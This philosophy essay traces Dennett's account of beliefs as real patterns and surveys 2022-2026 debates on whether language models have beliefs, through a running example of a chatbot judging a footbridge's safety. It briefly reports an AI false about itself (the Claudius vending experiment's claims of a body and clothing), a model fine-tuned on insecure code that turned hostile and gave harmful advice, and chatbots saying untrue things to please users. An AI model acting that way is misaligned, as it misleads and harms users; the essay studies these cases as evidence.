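In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, Dennett (1981) borrowed two terms from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach to explain what sort of thing a belief is if it is not a part of the believer. Illata are things that a theory posits as causes, such as electrons. Abstracta are things that we define in terms of other things so that we can calculate with them, such as centres of gravity. Scientists can look for illata and may find that they don't exist, as happened with phlogiston. But a hoop's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, and finding nothing there wouldn't show that the hoop has no centre of gravity.

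Dennett classed beliefs as abstracta, although he allowed that the ordinary notion of belief has features of both abstracta and illata. One reason was to separate two empirical claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs, which Dennett thought was established beyond doubt. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour, with an inner sentence for each belief, as Fodor held. If beliefs were illata, neuroscientists would have to confirm the second claim before we could say that anyone believes anything.

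Another reason was that language makes our attitudes look more exact than they are. Dennett imagined a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer didn't want any particular number, but if he had to name one, people would assume he had wanted exactly that many. Similarly, we constantly have to put our convictions into definite sentences, which tempts us to conclude that the sentences were in our heads all along.

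Dennett expected some version of the inner-language theory to prove correct, because a finite brain deals with an almost unlimited variety of situations, and a language was the only known system of representation that would let it do so. He objected only to treating the theory as obvious.

Calling beliefs abstract objects doesn't show that they are worth taking seriously. Dennett illustrated this with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but useless. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he tried to explain what makes some abstract objects worth taking seriously when this one isn't.

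### Counting the bits

Dennett began with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which made five black bars. The program also added errors, few in some pictures and so many in one that no bars were visible. Dennett asked when we should say the bars are really there.

Dennett took his answer from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if no exact description of it takes fewer bits than listing it item by item. It has a pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

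A smaller example makes the counting easier. Take a single row of 128 dots, in stripes of eight black dots and eight white ones, except that three dots have the wrong colour. To send it dot by dot takes one bit for each dot, or 128 bits. The alternative is to describe the stripes and then list the errors:

| What the message gives | Bits |
|---|---|
| Colour of the first stripe | 1 |
| Width of the stripes, from 1 to 128 | 7 |
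| Number of errors, from 0 to 127 | 7 |
| Positions of the three errors, 7 bits each | 21 |
| Total | 36 |

The receiver can rebuild the row exactly from these 36 bits, so the stripes are a real pattern in it. Each further error adds 7 bits. With 16 errors the message takes 127 bits, which is still just shorter than the list. With 17 it takes 134 bits, so the sender would use fewer bits by sending the list.

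Seventeen errors don't necessarily destroy the pattern, because there may be a shorter way to describe them. The sender and receiver could number all the possible ways of choosing 17 dots out of 128. There are about 2⁶⁹ of these, so the sender can specify the right one in 70 bits, and the whole message takes 85 bits. Dennett's noisier pictures need a method like this. He described one as bars with 25 per cent noise. If that means a quarter of its 900 dots are wrong, listing them at 10 bits each would take 2,250 bits, while numbering the possible sets of errors reduces the whole picture to roughly 750 bits.

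The test is hard to pass. There are 2¹²⁸ different rows of 128 dots, but fewer than 2³⁷ messages of 36 bits or less, so whatever code we use, fewer than one row in 2⁹¹ can have a description that short. Nearly all rows have no description much shorter than themselves, so the striped row is unusual in having one.

A sender could cheat by choosing a row at random and agreeing to call it "Alf". Dennett replied that a description must belong to a general system, and that a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures. This reply doesn't quite cover a code that names only one row. But the receiver would need a codebook that contains the row, and if we count the codebook as part of the message, the name doesn't make the message shorter. Later philosophers have made the test more exact. Manolo Martínez and a co-author, for example, based theirs on conditional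 Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data given another.

A pattern can be real even if we can't see it. If someone divided Dennett's rows into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a single symbol, people could no longer see the bars, because stripes of ten dots don't divide evenly into groups of four. Creatures with different senses or interests might see them immediately. So Dennett could say both that a pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it and that finding it takes a certain point of view.

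### The Game of Life

Rows of dots don't do anything, so Dennett turned to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Each cell's state at the next tick of the clock depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

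Suppose that only three cells are on, in a horizontal line. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The cells at each end have only one, so they go off. The cells just above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it becomes horizontal again.

A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. After 400 ticks it will be 100 cells across and 100 down from where it started. Getting the same answer from the basic rule on a grid of 200 by 200 cells would mean applying the rule 16 million times. Unlike that calculation, which is certain, the quick prediction holds only if nothing gets in the glider's way. No cell ever moves, so we might wonder whether the glider really does. Dennett suggested that we should at least agree that the moving pattern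 is real.

Other configurations destroy gliders or produce streams of them, and in principle one can combine these configurations into a universal computer, which could run any chess program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. At a millimetre each, they would fill a screen three kilometres across. Viewed from far enough away to see the whole screen, the cells would blur into a faint glow. Someone who guessed that the glow was playing chess could work out its most likely move in her head and so predict which stream of gliders would appear next, without calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

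Nozick's Martians are like someone who knows the rule for each cell and nothing else. We can all be in that position in the Game of Life, since there is only one law and nothing is hidden. The chess player's pattern is still there, and using it still saves an enormous amount of work. So this kind of description can be useful even to someone who knows all the physics. Searle would say that the configuration isn't thinking about chess at all, and the example doesn't refute him. Dennett claimed only that his view of belief was "quite possibly right", because a parallel view is clearly right about simpler things.

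### Patterns without a matching mechanism

A representationalist may think that a pattern as orderly as human belief must come from something equally orderly inside. The program that printed Dennett's bars worked that way, since it produced perfect bars and then added errors. Fodor thought everyday psychology works because we have inner sentences that correspond to the perfect bars.

But Dennett also produced bars by a different method. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five points along each row and thinned out gradually on either side. A second program then repeatedly picked three positions, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. This slowly removed stray dots and sharpened the edges until the picture looked much like the others, although nothing in the process specified a bar with a sharp edge.

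Dennett thought that what goes on in a brain may be continuous and many-sided, and may look like a set of separate, definite beliefs only once it is put into words. He took this idea from Churchland, who compared a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid. Churchland concluded that we should expect to give up talking about beliefs, but Dennett concluded that belief attributions are indirect measurements of something spread through a person's brain and body. He held that they are true enough as long as they keep predicting as well as they do.

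### Whether a pattern can make anything happen

Several people who read a draft of *Real Patterns* took Dennett to be saying that beliefs have no effects. If a belief is only a pattern in what a person does, it may seem unable to cause what she does. Dennett replied that these readers were relying on too narrow an idea of causation, drawn from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

Dennett's example was a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people who pass it in New York will believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters will make less difference than changing what the sign means to its readers. We can test this by varying one thing at a time, as we would with any other cause. In Dennett's view, someone who has found a predictive pattern of this sort has already found a causal power.

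Prediction alone doesn't justify that last step. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one. The restaurant sign is a better case because we can change what people believe and see whether the crowd changes. The argument depends on that experiment, so a pattern that let us predict things but not influence them would not be enough.

Critics can still object, as they could to Baker, that events in the brain already explain what the person does, and Dennett's answer is much like hers. The objection rests on the assumption that a state's causal powers must depend only on the small-scale structure of the thing that has it. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejected this assumption and argued that even Dennett had conceded too much to it. The comparison with centres of gravity also helps answer the objection, since a bus may tip over because its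 centre of gravity is too high, even though the forces act on its seats, passengers and wheels.

### Two good interpretations of one person

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a long, noisy series. Jones expects simple stripes and is wrong a quarter of the time. Brown uses a complicated rule that also predicts most of the exceptions, so he is wrong only one time in twenty. If each bet wins or loses one euro, Jones makes 50 cents a bet on average and Brown makes 90. Brown tells Jones that his own pattern is the real one. But Jones's rule is so easy to use that he can bet twice as often, so he earns slightly more than Brown. Dennett thought both patterns were real and neither man had to give his up.

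Here Brown has simply noticed more than Jones. Dennett went on to a harder case in which they interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but sometimes they predict different things. When they do, each is right about as often as the other, and neither can learn from his failures how to do better. For example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett held that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

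Davidson accepted that different interpretations could be equally good, but he compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the disagreement between interpretations, since people who use different temperature scales never have reason to bet against each other.

An obvious objection is that if Ella kills herself, Brown was right about her. Dennett answered that Jones may treat her suicide as noise, just as Brown does when he expects her to order steak and she orders lobster. The evidence will favour Brown in her last moments, but in Dennett's view neither interpretation took account of the small details that would have settled the matter earlier, and Jones had always expected some mistakes.

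This reply is more convincing about Ella's life as a whole than about its end. Once she has acted, Jones can hardly keep denying that she intended to. But both interpretations fitted equally well in the months before, so what she believed and wanted then may remain open.

The Bactra Review of *Brainchildren*, a book of Dennett's essays, raises a mathematical difficulty. It cites a theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield on the best way to predict a process from its past. Among the descriptions that predict as well as possible, the simplest is unique, apart from cases with zero probability. The reviewer declined to say how this affects Dennett's view. It seems to affect it little, because Jones and Brown are not trying to predict as well as possible. They both give up some accuracy for a description that a person can use, and two such simplifications can be equally good even if there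 is only one best description, which in Ella's case might not mention beliefs at all.

Dennett gave no example of a real person with two such interpretations, and in 1981 he had thought that radically different ones were a negligible possibility for human beings in practice. Bennett agreed with him that where no evidence could settle what an animal believes, there is nothing to settle, but said he had no idea how often this happens. More familiar cases include people who deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things. A strong realist would say that such a person has definite beliefs that we can't discover. On Dennett's mild realism, there may be no answer to what the person believes, and if so, that is an objective fact about the person.

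### Realism, or instrumentalism under another name

When Dennett argued in 1991 that beliefs are real, critics had some reason to suspect that he had changed only the label on his view. Four years earlier, at the end of *The Intentional Stance*, he had described what he saw as an emerging consensus among interpretationists. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* summarises that consensus as the view that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs", but that talk of them is "practically indispensable".

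Bennett suggested that much of the conflict could be removed by separating the question of how far statements such as "she believes that it is raining" are true from the question of whether the world contains items called beliefs. Someone can consistently hold that the statements are perfectly true while doubting that such items exist, much as a person can have a good sense of humour without containing a thing that is her sense of humour. On this reading, Dennett was a realist about the statements but had reservations about treating beliefs as items. Bennett also thought that the word "stance" did Dennett harm because it made him sound as if he thought anyone could attribute any beliefs they liked.

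Dennett distinguished his view from weaker ones by comparing everyday psychology with astrology. The philosopher Richard Rorty held that the pattern we find when we attribute beliefs exists only for the people who see it. But astrologers see patterns in events too, and Dennett remarked that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. People who bet on what others believe and want do much better than chance. If people can lose money by betting on an attribution, its truth isn't just a matter of agreement among those who make it.

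Churchland expected neuroscientists to find a better pattern, after which nobody would need the pattern of beliefs. Dennett accepted that an account of every neuron would predict more. He denied that this would make the simpler pattern unreal, since engineers still use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate. A description that took years to apply would be no improvement for predicting whether a person will duck when a brick comes towards her.

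Dennett said his view was clearer than either label, "realism" or "instrumentalism", and left the choice between them to anyone who still found the words helpful. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is still unclear how much realism Dennett was committed to. Millhouse proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern.

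There is good reason to want a stricter test, because Dennett compared a description only with a complete list of the data, which is easy to improve on. A record of whether a boiler is on or off in each minute of a day takes 1,440 bits. We can shorten it by saying what the thermostat believes and wants, or just as much by saying that it turns the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The regularity is real either way, but Dennett's test gives no reason to call it a belief. Bennett's condition would exclude the belief attribution because it compares the attribution with the best mechanical description instead of the list.

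### The chess computer again

Dennett restated his theory in *Intentional Systems Theory*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* (2009). He presented it as an account of what we mean by words such as "believe" and "want" and what we assume when we use them. He also classed the intentional stance as a kind of design stance, as McCarthy had suggested thirty years earlier.

His main example was still the chess computer, which usually has several dozen legal moves. Its opponent may not know which one it will make, but can nearly always narrow them to four or five.

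This is enough to pass Dennett's 1991 test. If there are 32 legal moves, recording the computer's choice takes 5 bits. If we have narrowed them down to four, it takes 2. Over a game of forty moves, this saves 120 bits out of 200, minus the bits needed to record any moves outside those four. Unlike the thermostat's behavior, the computer's play also can't be described as briefly by a simple mechanical rule. On Dennett's later view, then, people who say the computer wants to protect its queen are saying something true, not pretending, whenever that desire is part of the best interpretation of its play.

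By the standard Dennett set with the thermostat, however, very little ties the computer's beliefs to chess. The same program could direct two toy armies that moved by the same rules, without any change inside the computer.

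## Philosophers on whether language models have beliefs, 2022 to 2026

An opponent has to infer a chess computer's beliefs from its moves, whereas a chatbot states its supposed beliefs in ordinary sentences, on almost any subject, and gives reasons for them if a user asks. No one could reinterpret a conversation about footbridges as a battle between toy armies, as they could a game of chess. But attributing beliefs to a chatbot is difficult in a new way, because a small change in what the user types can make it state the opposite of what it stated a minute earlier.

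Suppose a council officer gives a chatbot an inspection report on a footbridge and asks whether the bridge is safe. The chatbot says it is. She then tells it to play a sceptic, and it says the bridge is not safe. The chatbot might believe the first statement, the second, both or neither.

The chatbot may have been acting in its first answer as well as its second, whereas we would assume that a human engineer who gave both answers believed the first. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Developers first adjust the model until it predicts existing text well, including text by careful engineers, cranks and novelists. They then adjust it further to produce the kind of replies that human or AI raters prefer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models*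 (2026) describes an account on which the first stage teaches the model a range of characters and the second selects one of them, a helpful assistant with its own beliefs and values. If that account is right, the officer was already talking to a character before she asked for a sceptic.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin sorted views by their answers to two questions: whether language models have mental states, and whether it is appropriate for users to talk as if they do. Some people answer no to both. Others think such talk is false but useful, like talk about the characters in a novel. Shevlin was drawn to the view that language models may really have minimal kinds of beliefs and desires. He set aside whether they are conscious and what gives a mental state its content, and he accepted that his arguments will seem incomplete to anyone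 who thinks belief depends on those issues.

### Explanations that leave beliefs out

People who answer no to both questions often say that a chatbot only predicts the next word. In their view, it wrote that the bridge was safe because those words were likely to follow the officer's question, so we don't need a belief to explain its answer. Shevlin replied with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that we can describe an information-processing system by its purpose, by the procedure it follows, or by the physical parts that carry it out. The purpose of our sense of temperature, for example, is to detect when it is too hot or too cold. Its procedure is to compare signals from warm and cold sensors, and its physical parts are nerve cells. These descriptions can all be true at once, so even a complete account of the nerve cells wouldn't show that nobody believes it is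 cold.

This reply answers the "only" in the argument, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has beliefs, since we can describe a thermostat at several levels too. Shevlin also thought the argument contained a useful point, because some mental concepts, which he called deep, depend on the mechanism. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they can do tasks that most people do with images, such as working out how an object would look if rotated. We say that they do these tasks without mental imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin thought belief was relatively shallow, because we attribute beliefs to people mostly by how they behave over time. A representationalist would count belief as deep.

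Another argument is that a chatbot trained on text has never encountered a bridge. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the islanders. When an islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus can't understand what it is, because it has never seen anything on land. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein replied that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lay behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They weren't sure whether it could represent the catapult. They also pointed out that bridges are causally connected to the network through the people who saw and wrote about them, and that many newer models take in pictures as well as text.

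The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having any ideas of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) developed this comparison into a view they called bibliotechnism, which adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, the officer's two answers are like passages from two different books, which a library can hold without contradicting itself.

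One objection is that chatbots write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answered it with the example of a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" is new and false, but it still means something, because the program copied the name from meaningful text and kept the structure of a meaningful sentence. They argued that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The network takes words from its training text and reliably combines them into sentences that people can understand, but it would produce gibberish if developers had trained it on gibberish.

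New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had ever used it for him before, it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. The same could happen with the footbridge if the chatbot calls a rusty plate in the inspection report "Plate N" and then recommends replacing Plate N. The label would refer to that plate even though no earlier text had used it that way.

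A defender of the library view has to find some person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald considered four possibilities:

- The raters who helped train the model might supply them. But Lederman and Mahowald expected that models trained without raters could use new names too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer to things. But a team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its output then meant nothing.
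- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the model could produce the same text in response to a randomly generated prompt.
- The reader might give the name its reference by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald found this the most promising reply, but it seems to count too many things as language. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

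The puzzle would be solved if the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre and believed certain things about him. Interpretationists can accept this solution if attributing such states to language models explains the models' behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, an attribution does this if it predicts behaviour accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. A description of the stock responses of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would predict its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it would. No such simple description is available for a modern language model.

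Novel reference is evidence of belief only if a new name needs a thinker behind it in order to refer. Some philosophers think it does, because they hold that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate. They think chatbots have no such intentions, so they conclude that chatbot output means nothing. On their view, when the officer reads "The bridge is safe", the words resemble an English sentence but make no claim. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) rejected this conclusion without crediting chatbots with minds. They held that the output has its ordinary meaning because of the social conventions of the language, and that meaning is "a low bar". People who complain that a chatbot has invented a quotation already assume that its words mean something, since otherwise they couldn't be false. If Stone and Stojnić's account also covers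 newly invented names, we can explain how "Marion Starlight" refers without attributing any beliefs to GPT-4.

### Role play

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against saying that language models "believe" or "know" things in the sense that people do. He argued that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. In 2023 he proposed, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, that we describe chatbots as playing roles. They wrote that we could then keep using words like "belief" and "goal" to make sense of chatbots "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism".

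They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. We would therefore be wrong to say that it believed all along that the object was, for example, a teapot.

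On this view, the assistant says the bridge is safe, the sceptic says it isn't, and neither statement is the chatbot's own opinion. The officer could repeat the test from twenty questions by asking her first question again in fifty new conversations. If the chatbot said "safe" in about half of them, she would have little reason to attribute either belief to it. If it said "safe" in all fifty, the comparison with the game would fail, but she still wouldn't know whether the consistency came from a belief or from a well-trained role.

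Shanahan and his co-authors offered role play mainly as a way of talking. Shevlin considered the stronger claim that language models have no mental states at all, which he called the Mere Roleplayers view. This view is most plausible for what chatbots say about themselves. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in its offices. The chatbot, nicknamed Claudius, claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so it could do neither. People constantly write about their clothes, feelings and opinions, so a network trained on their writing will produce such claims whether or not they are true of it. It will also produce the words "I believe the bridge is safe" whether or not it has that belief, so the words are not strong evidence that it does.

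Shevlin's main objection was that role play normally requires an actor. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor, who has real beliefs and intentions, means it to. Similarly, we can predict what characters in novels will do because a novelist with a mind worked it out. If language models have no mental states, it is unclear why we can predict what they do by treating them as if they did.

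One answer is that the training text came from people with minds, and the network recombines it. Shevlin compared this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of the rest. The result can make sense even though no player planned it. He thought the comparison fit earlier models, which drifted from one voice to another, but not current assistants, which keep to a role while they search the web, incorporate what they find and work with other programs.

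A further difficulty is that the two characters in the footbridge example agree about almost everything in the report except whether the bridge is safe. To play a sceptic well, the chatbot has to raise doubts about this bridge in particular, such as the rusty plate or the nine years since anyone tested the cables. The assistant relied on the same facts when it said that the bridge was safe. If something in the network keeps track of the plate's condition and plays a part in both roles, a representationalist could regard it as a belief about the plate, whether or not the chatbot has a belief about the bridge's safety.

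### Theories on which chatbots may have beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether chatbots meet the conditions set by existing theories of belief, starting with interpretationism. A chatbot that only writes text may seem to do too little to be interpreted as pursuing goals. They replied that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs, and that language models can now do more than write replies. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails. If the council used an agent like this and it said the bridge was safe, the officer could check whether it then booked a routine inspection or drafted a closure notice.

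Goldstein and Levinstein gave three reasons for caution about agents. The agents' goals come from a user's instructions, most agents start each session with no memory of the last, and their training may have given them a patchwork of habits instead of a settled set of values. The first two reasons seem weak, because many employees work towards goals someone else set, and a person with severe amnesia can still believe for ten minutes that a bridge is safe. The third is more serious, because there may be no coherent set of beliefs and desires that fits what an agent does.

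Goldstein and Levinstein considered instability potentially the most damaging problem, and they suggested two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that conflicting statements in two conversations come from two agents. Alternatively, the chatbot may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which sometimes leads it to say things it doesn't believe. The officer got both answers about the footbridge in one conversation, so only the second reply helps there. The chatbot may have said that the bridge was unsafe only because she had asked for a sceptic.

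But if we use that reply to dismiss every inconsistency as insincerity, no set of answers could count against a belief, so we need another way to tell which statement was sincere. Researchers can look inside the network for a state that meets conditions such as those Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed, or they can compare what a chatbot says with what it chooses, as Smolin and Wilder did in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). The officer could also drop the role play and ask in one conversation whether the bridge is safe and in another whether it is dangerous. If the chatbot said yes both times, neither pretence nor a change in the evidence would explain the conflict.

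Goldstein and Levinstein also answered an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that people believe something only if they are able to give it up when they get strong evidence against it. A network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after training, so the network may seem unable to revise a belief. But a chatbot can take account of what it reads during a conversation. If the officer adds that a diver has found a crack in one of the piers, the chatbot may well withdraw its first answer. That would meet Helton's condition if the belief belongs to the conversation and not to the fixed network.

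They concluded that language models represent the world, but that it remains open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They thought representationalists were in a better position to find out, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a network.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) made a more definite case from interpretationism. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports their proposal that we can predict what a chatbot does in a conversation by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt tells it to pursue. On this account, the chatbot in the footbridge case believed that the bridge was safe, said so because it wanted to be honest, and then argued the opposite because the officer had given it a new goal. The account predicts that it will return to its first answer when she tells it to stop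 acting. If it still insists that the bridge is unsafe, playing the sceptic may have changed what it believes, or it may never have had a settled belief.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defended what they called the Whole Hog Thesis, that advanced language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions in full. They started from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. They inferred mental states from these abilities, arguing, for example, that something that answers a question generally knows the answer and therefore believes it. They didn't think chatbots' mistakes counted against this, because people also make things up and reason badly. On this view, the chatbot told the officer what it believed, then argued the other side because she asked it to.

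An advantage of Cappelen and Dever's method is that we are usually more confident that someone has answered a question than we are of any theory of belief. But critics can dispute its starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions. People also say that a test "found" an infection, and Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody concludes the test has a mind. A sentence can be the correct answer to a question without anyone having performed the act of answering it, and Baker thought in 1981 that computers couldn't perform such acts. So Cappelen and Dever need to show that "ChatGPT answered her" is literally true in the sense that implies knowledge, which is close to what they set out to prove.

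Other philosophers have looked for something between full belief and no belief. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel proposed the term belief* for a state defined by how a language model tends to respond. Roughly, a model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely denies it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. In his view, human belief also involves dispositions to have certain experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge when you believed there was some, and belief* leaves these out. He thought GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital of France, because it kept to that answer when he suggested Nice, but not that cobalt comes two places after manganese in the periodic table, because its answers were inconsistent.

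Whether the chatbot believes* that the footbridge is safe depends on how it would respond to many other questions, such as whether a school group could cross tomorrow. Its performance as a sceptic would count for little if its other answers were consistent. The drawback is that the asterisk is lost in speech. Schwitzgebel expected people to drop it and say that language models have beliefs, which makes it easy to bring back the assumption of consciousness that he had left out.

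Keith Frankish also thinks it is useful to interpret chatbots as acting for reasons, but he attributes different reasons to them. He suggests that a chatbot is playing a game whose aim is to contribute suitably to a conversation. On this interpretation, it believes that "The bridge is safe" was a good reply to the officer's first question and that "The bridge is not safe" was a good reply once she had asked for a sceptic. These beliefs don't conflict. But what counts as a good reply to an engineering question depends largely on the condition of the bridge. A player who regularly does well at this game has to keep track of rusty plates and old cables, so it is hard to maintain that its beliefs are only about the conversation.

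Shevlin suggested we stop treating belief as all or nothing. People with Capgras delusion say an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they often don't work out who did it or why. Some philosophers think this state is partly like belief and partly like imagination. Shevlin proposed comparing states along several dimensions, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much emotion they carry. The chatbot's state about the footbridge might rank fairly high on the first two and at the bottom on the third, and it would last only as long as the conversation. A chess computer's states would rank lower because they are useful only in chess.

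This describes the similarities and differences well but leaves open how much of each feature is enough for belief. Shevlin compared deciding what counts as belief to deciding what counts as vision. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell, so an account of vertebrate vision includes details that an account of animal vision in general leaves out. Similarly, people and language models may share a general kind of state even if language models lack the particular kind found in people. Whether they do is a factual question, which Shevlin didn't claim to have answered.

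### What the believer would be

If the chatbot does believe that the footbridge is safe, the belief might belong to the trained network, which thousands of people may be using at once. Suppose another council gives the network a report that says one of the same bridge's piers has cracked, and it replies that the bridge is unsafe. If the network is the believer, it believes at the same time that the bridge is safe and that it is unsafe.

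David Chalmers (2025) rejected the view that the network is the believer, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. He also argued that a trained network is an abstract object, like a piece of music, and doesn't change as a conversation goes on. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation's first reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many other people's conversations too. These objections favor the instance, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. If the instance is the believer, the two councils dealt with two believers, each of which drew a reasonable conclusion from the report it had.

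A company may also switch to a different network partway through a conversation, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. Chalmers preferred to say that the officer is still talking to the same thing, which he called a thread: a series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

Jonathan Birch doubted that anything in a conversation with a language model lasts long enough to be a believer. The model runs once for each word it produces. Birch argued that the only connections between one run and the next are the written conversation and the similarity of the weights, which he thought were too weak to make the runs parts of one mind. He called the impression of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

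Beckmann and Butlin replied that the runs are much more closely connected than this. As the network processes each word, it stores intermediate results that later runs can use. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the run at position 101 draws on 64,000 separate channels, because it has 8 sets of stored results in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier positions. Some of these results resemble plans. When researchers had Claude write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a state that stood for "rabbit" before Claude had written the first word of the new line. That state helped lead Claude to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

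A different network can't use these stored results. If the company switched networks after the words "His hunger", the new one would have to process the conversation again and might work toward "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds where Chalmers counts one thread. But they also note that when the same network moves to a new server, it usually rebuilds its stored results from the text and gets almost exactly the same ones. This weakens their reply to Birch, because the conversation and the weights determine almost everything in those results. They can still say that in an uninterrupted conversation the earlier states produce the later ones, as they do in a person. Philosophers haven't settled whether that matters for personal identity, even in people.

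A chatbot can also change character during a conversation, which suggests that the beliefs might belong to a character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with its own beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is one example. Another appeared when researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to people or gave harmful advice on about half of their test questions, none of which were about code.

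On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins whenever a conversation moves to a different persona. On the model-persona view, there is one mind for each persona that a network supports, and it is present in every conversation where that persona is active. The table below shows how many believers there are on each view in three cases.

| Candidate for the believer | Two councils use the same assistant | The company switches networks in mid-conversation | A conversation moves to a new persona |
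|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Instance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Thread | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance-persona | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model-persona | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The instance-persona view keeps each believer consistent, but the new mind would start with access to everything the old one had worked out. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. We usually suppose that he was the same man with a changed personality, although people said he was "no longer Gage". The model-persona view brings back the problem of the two councils, because one assistant would believe both that the bridge was safe and that it wasn't. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind has separate branches with different experiences, much as one person can believe different things at different times. They regard the instance view and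 both persona views as serious candidates and don't choose between them.

The officer's sceptic probably doesn't count as a new persona on any of these views. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which playing a historical figure left a network's internal distinction between true and false statements largely unchanged. If playing a sceptic works the same way, the chatbot may have continued to represent the bridge as safe while arguing that it wasn't. But Beckmann and Butlin also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a network's internal marker of truth could change with the character it was playing, so an instruction to play a sceptic might have either effect.

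### The charge of anthropomorphism

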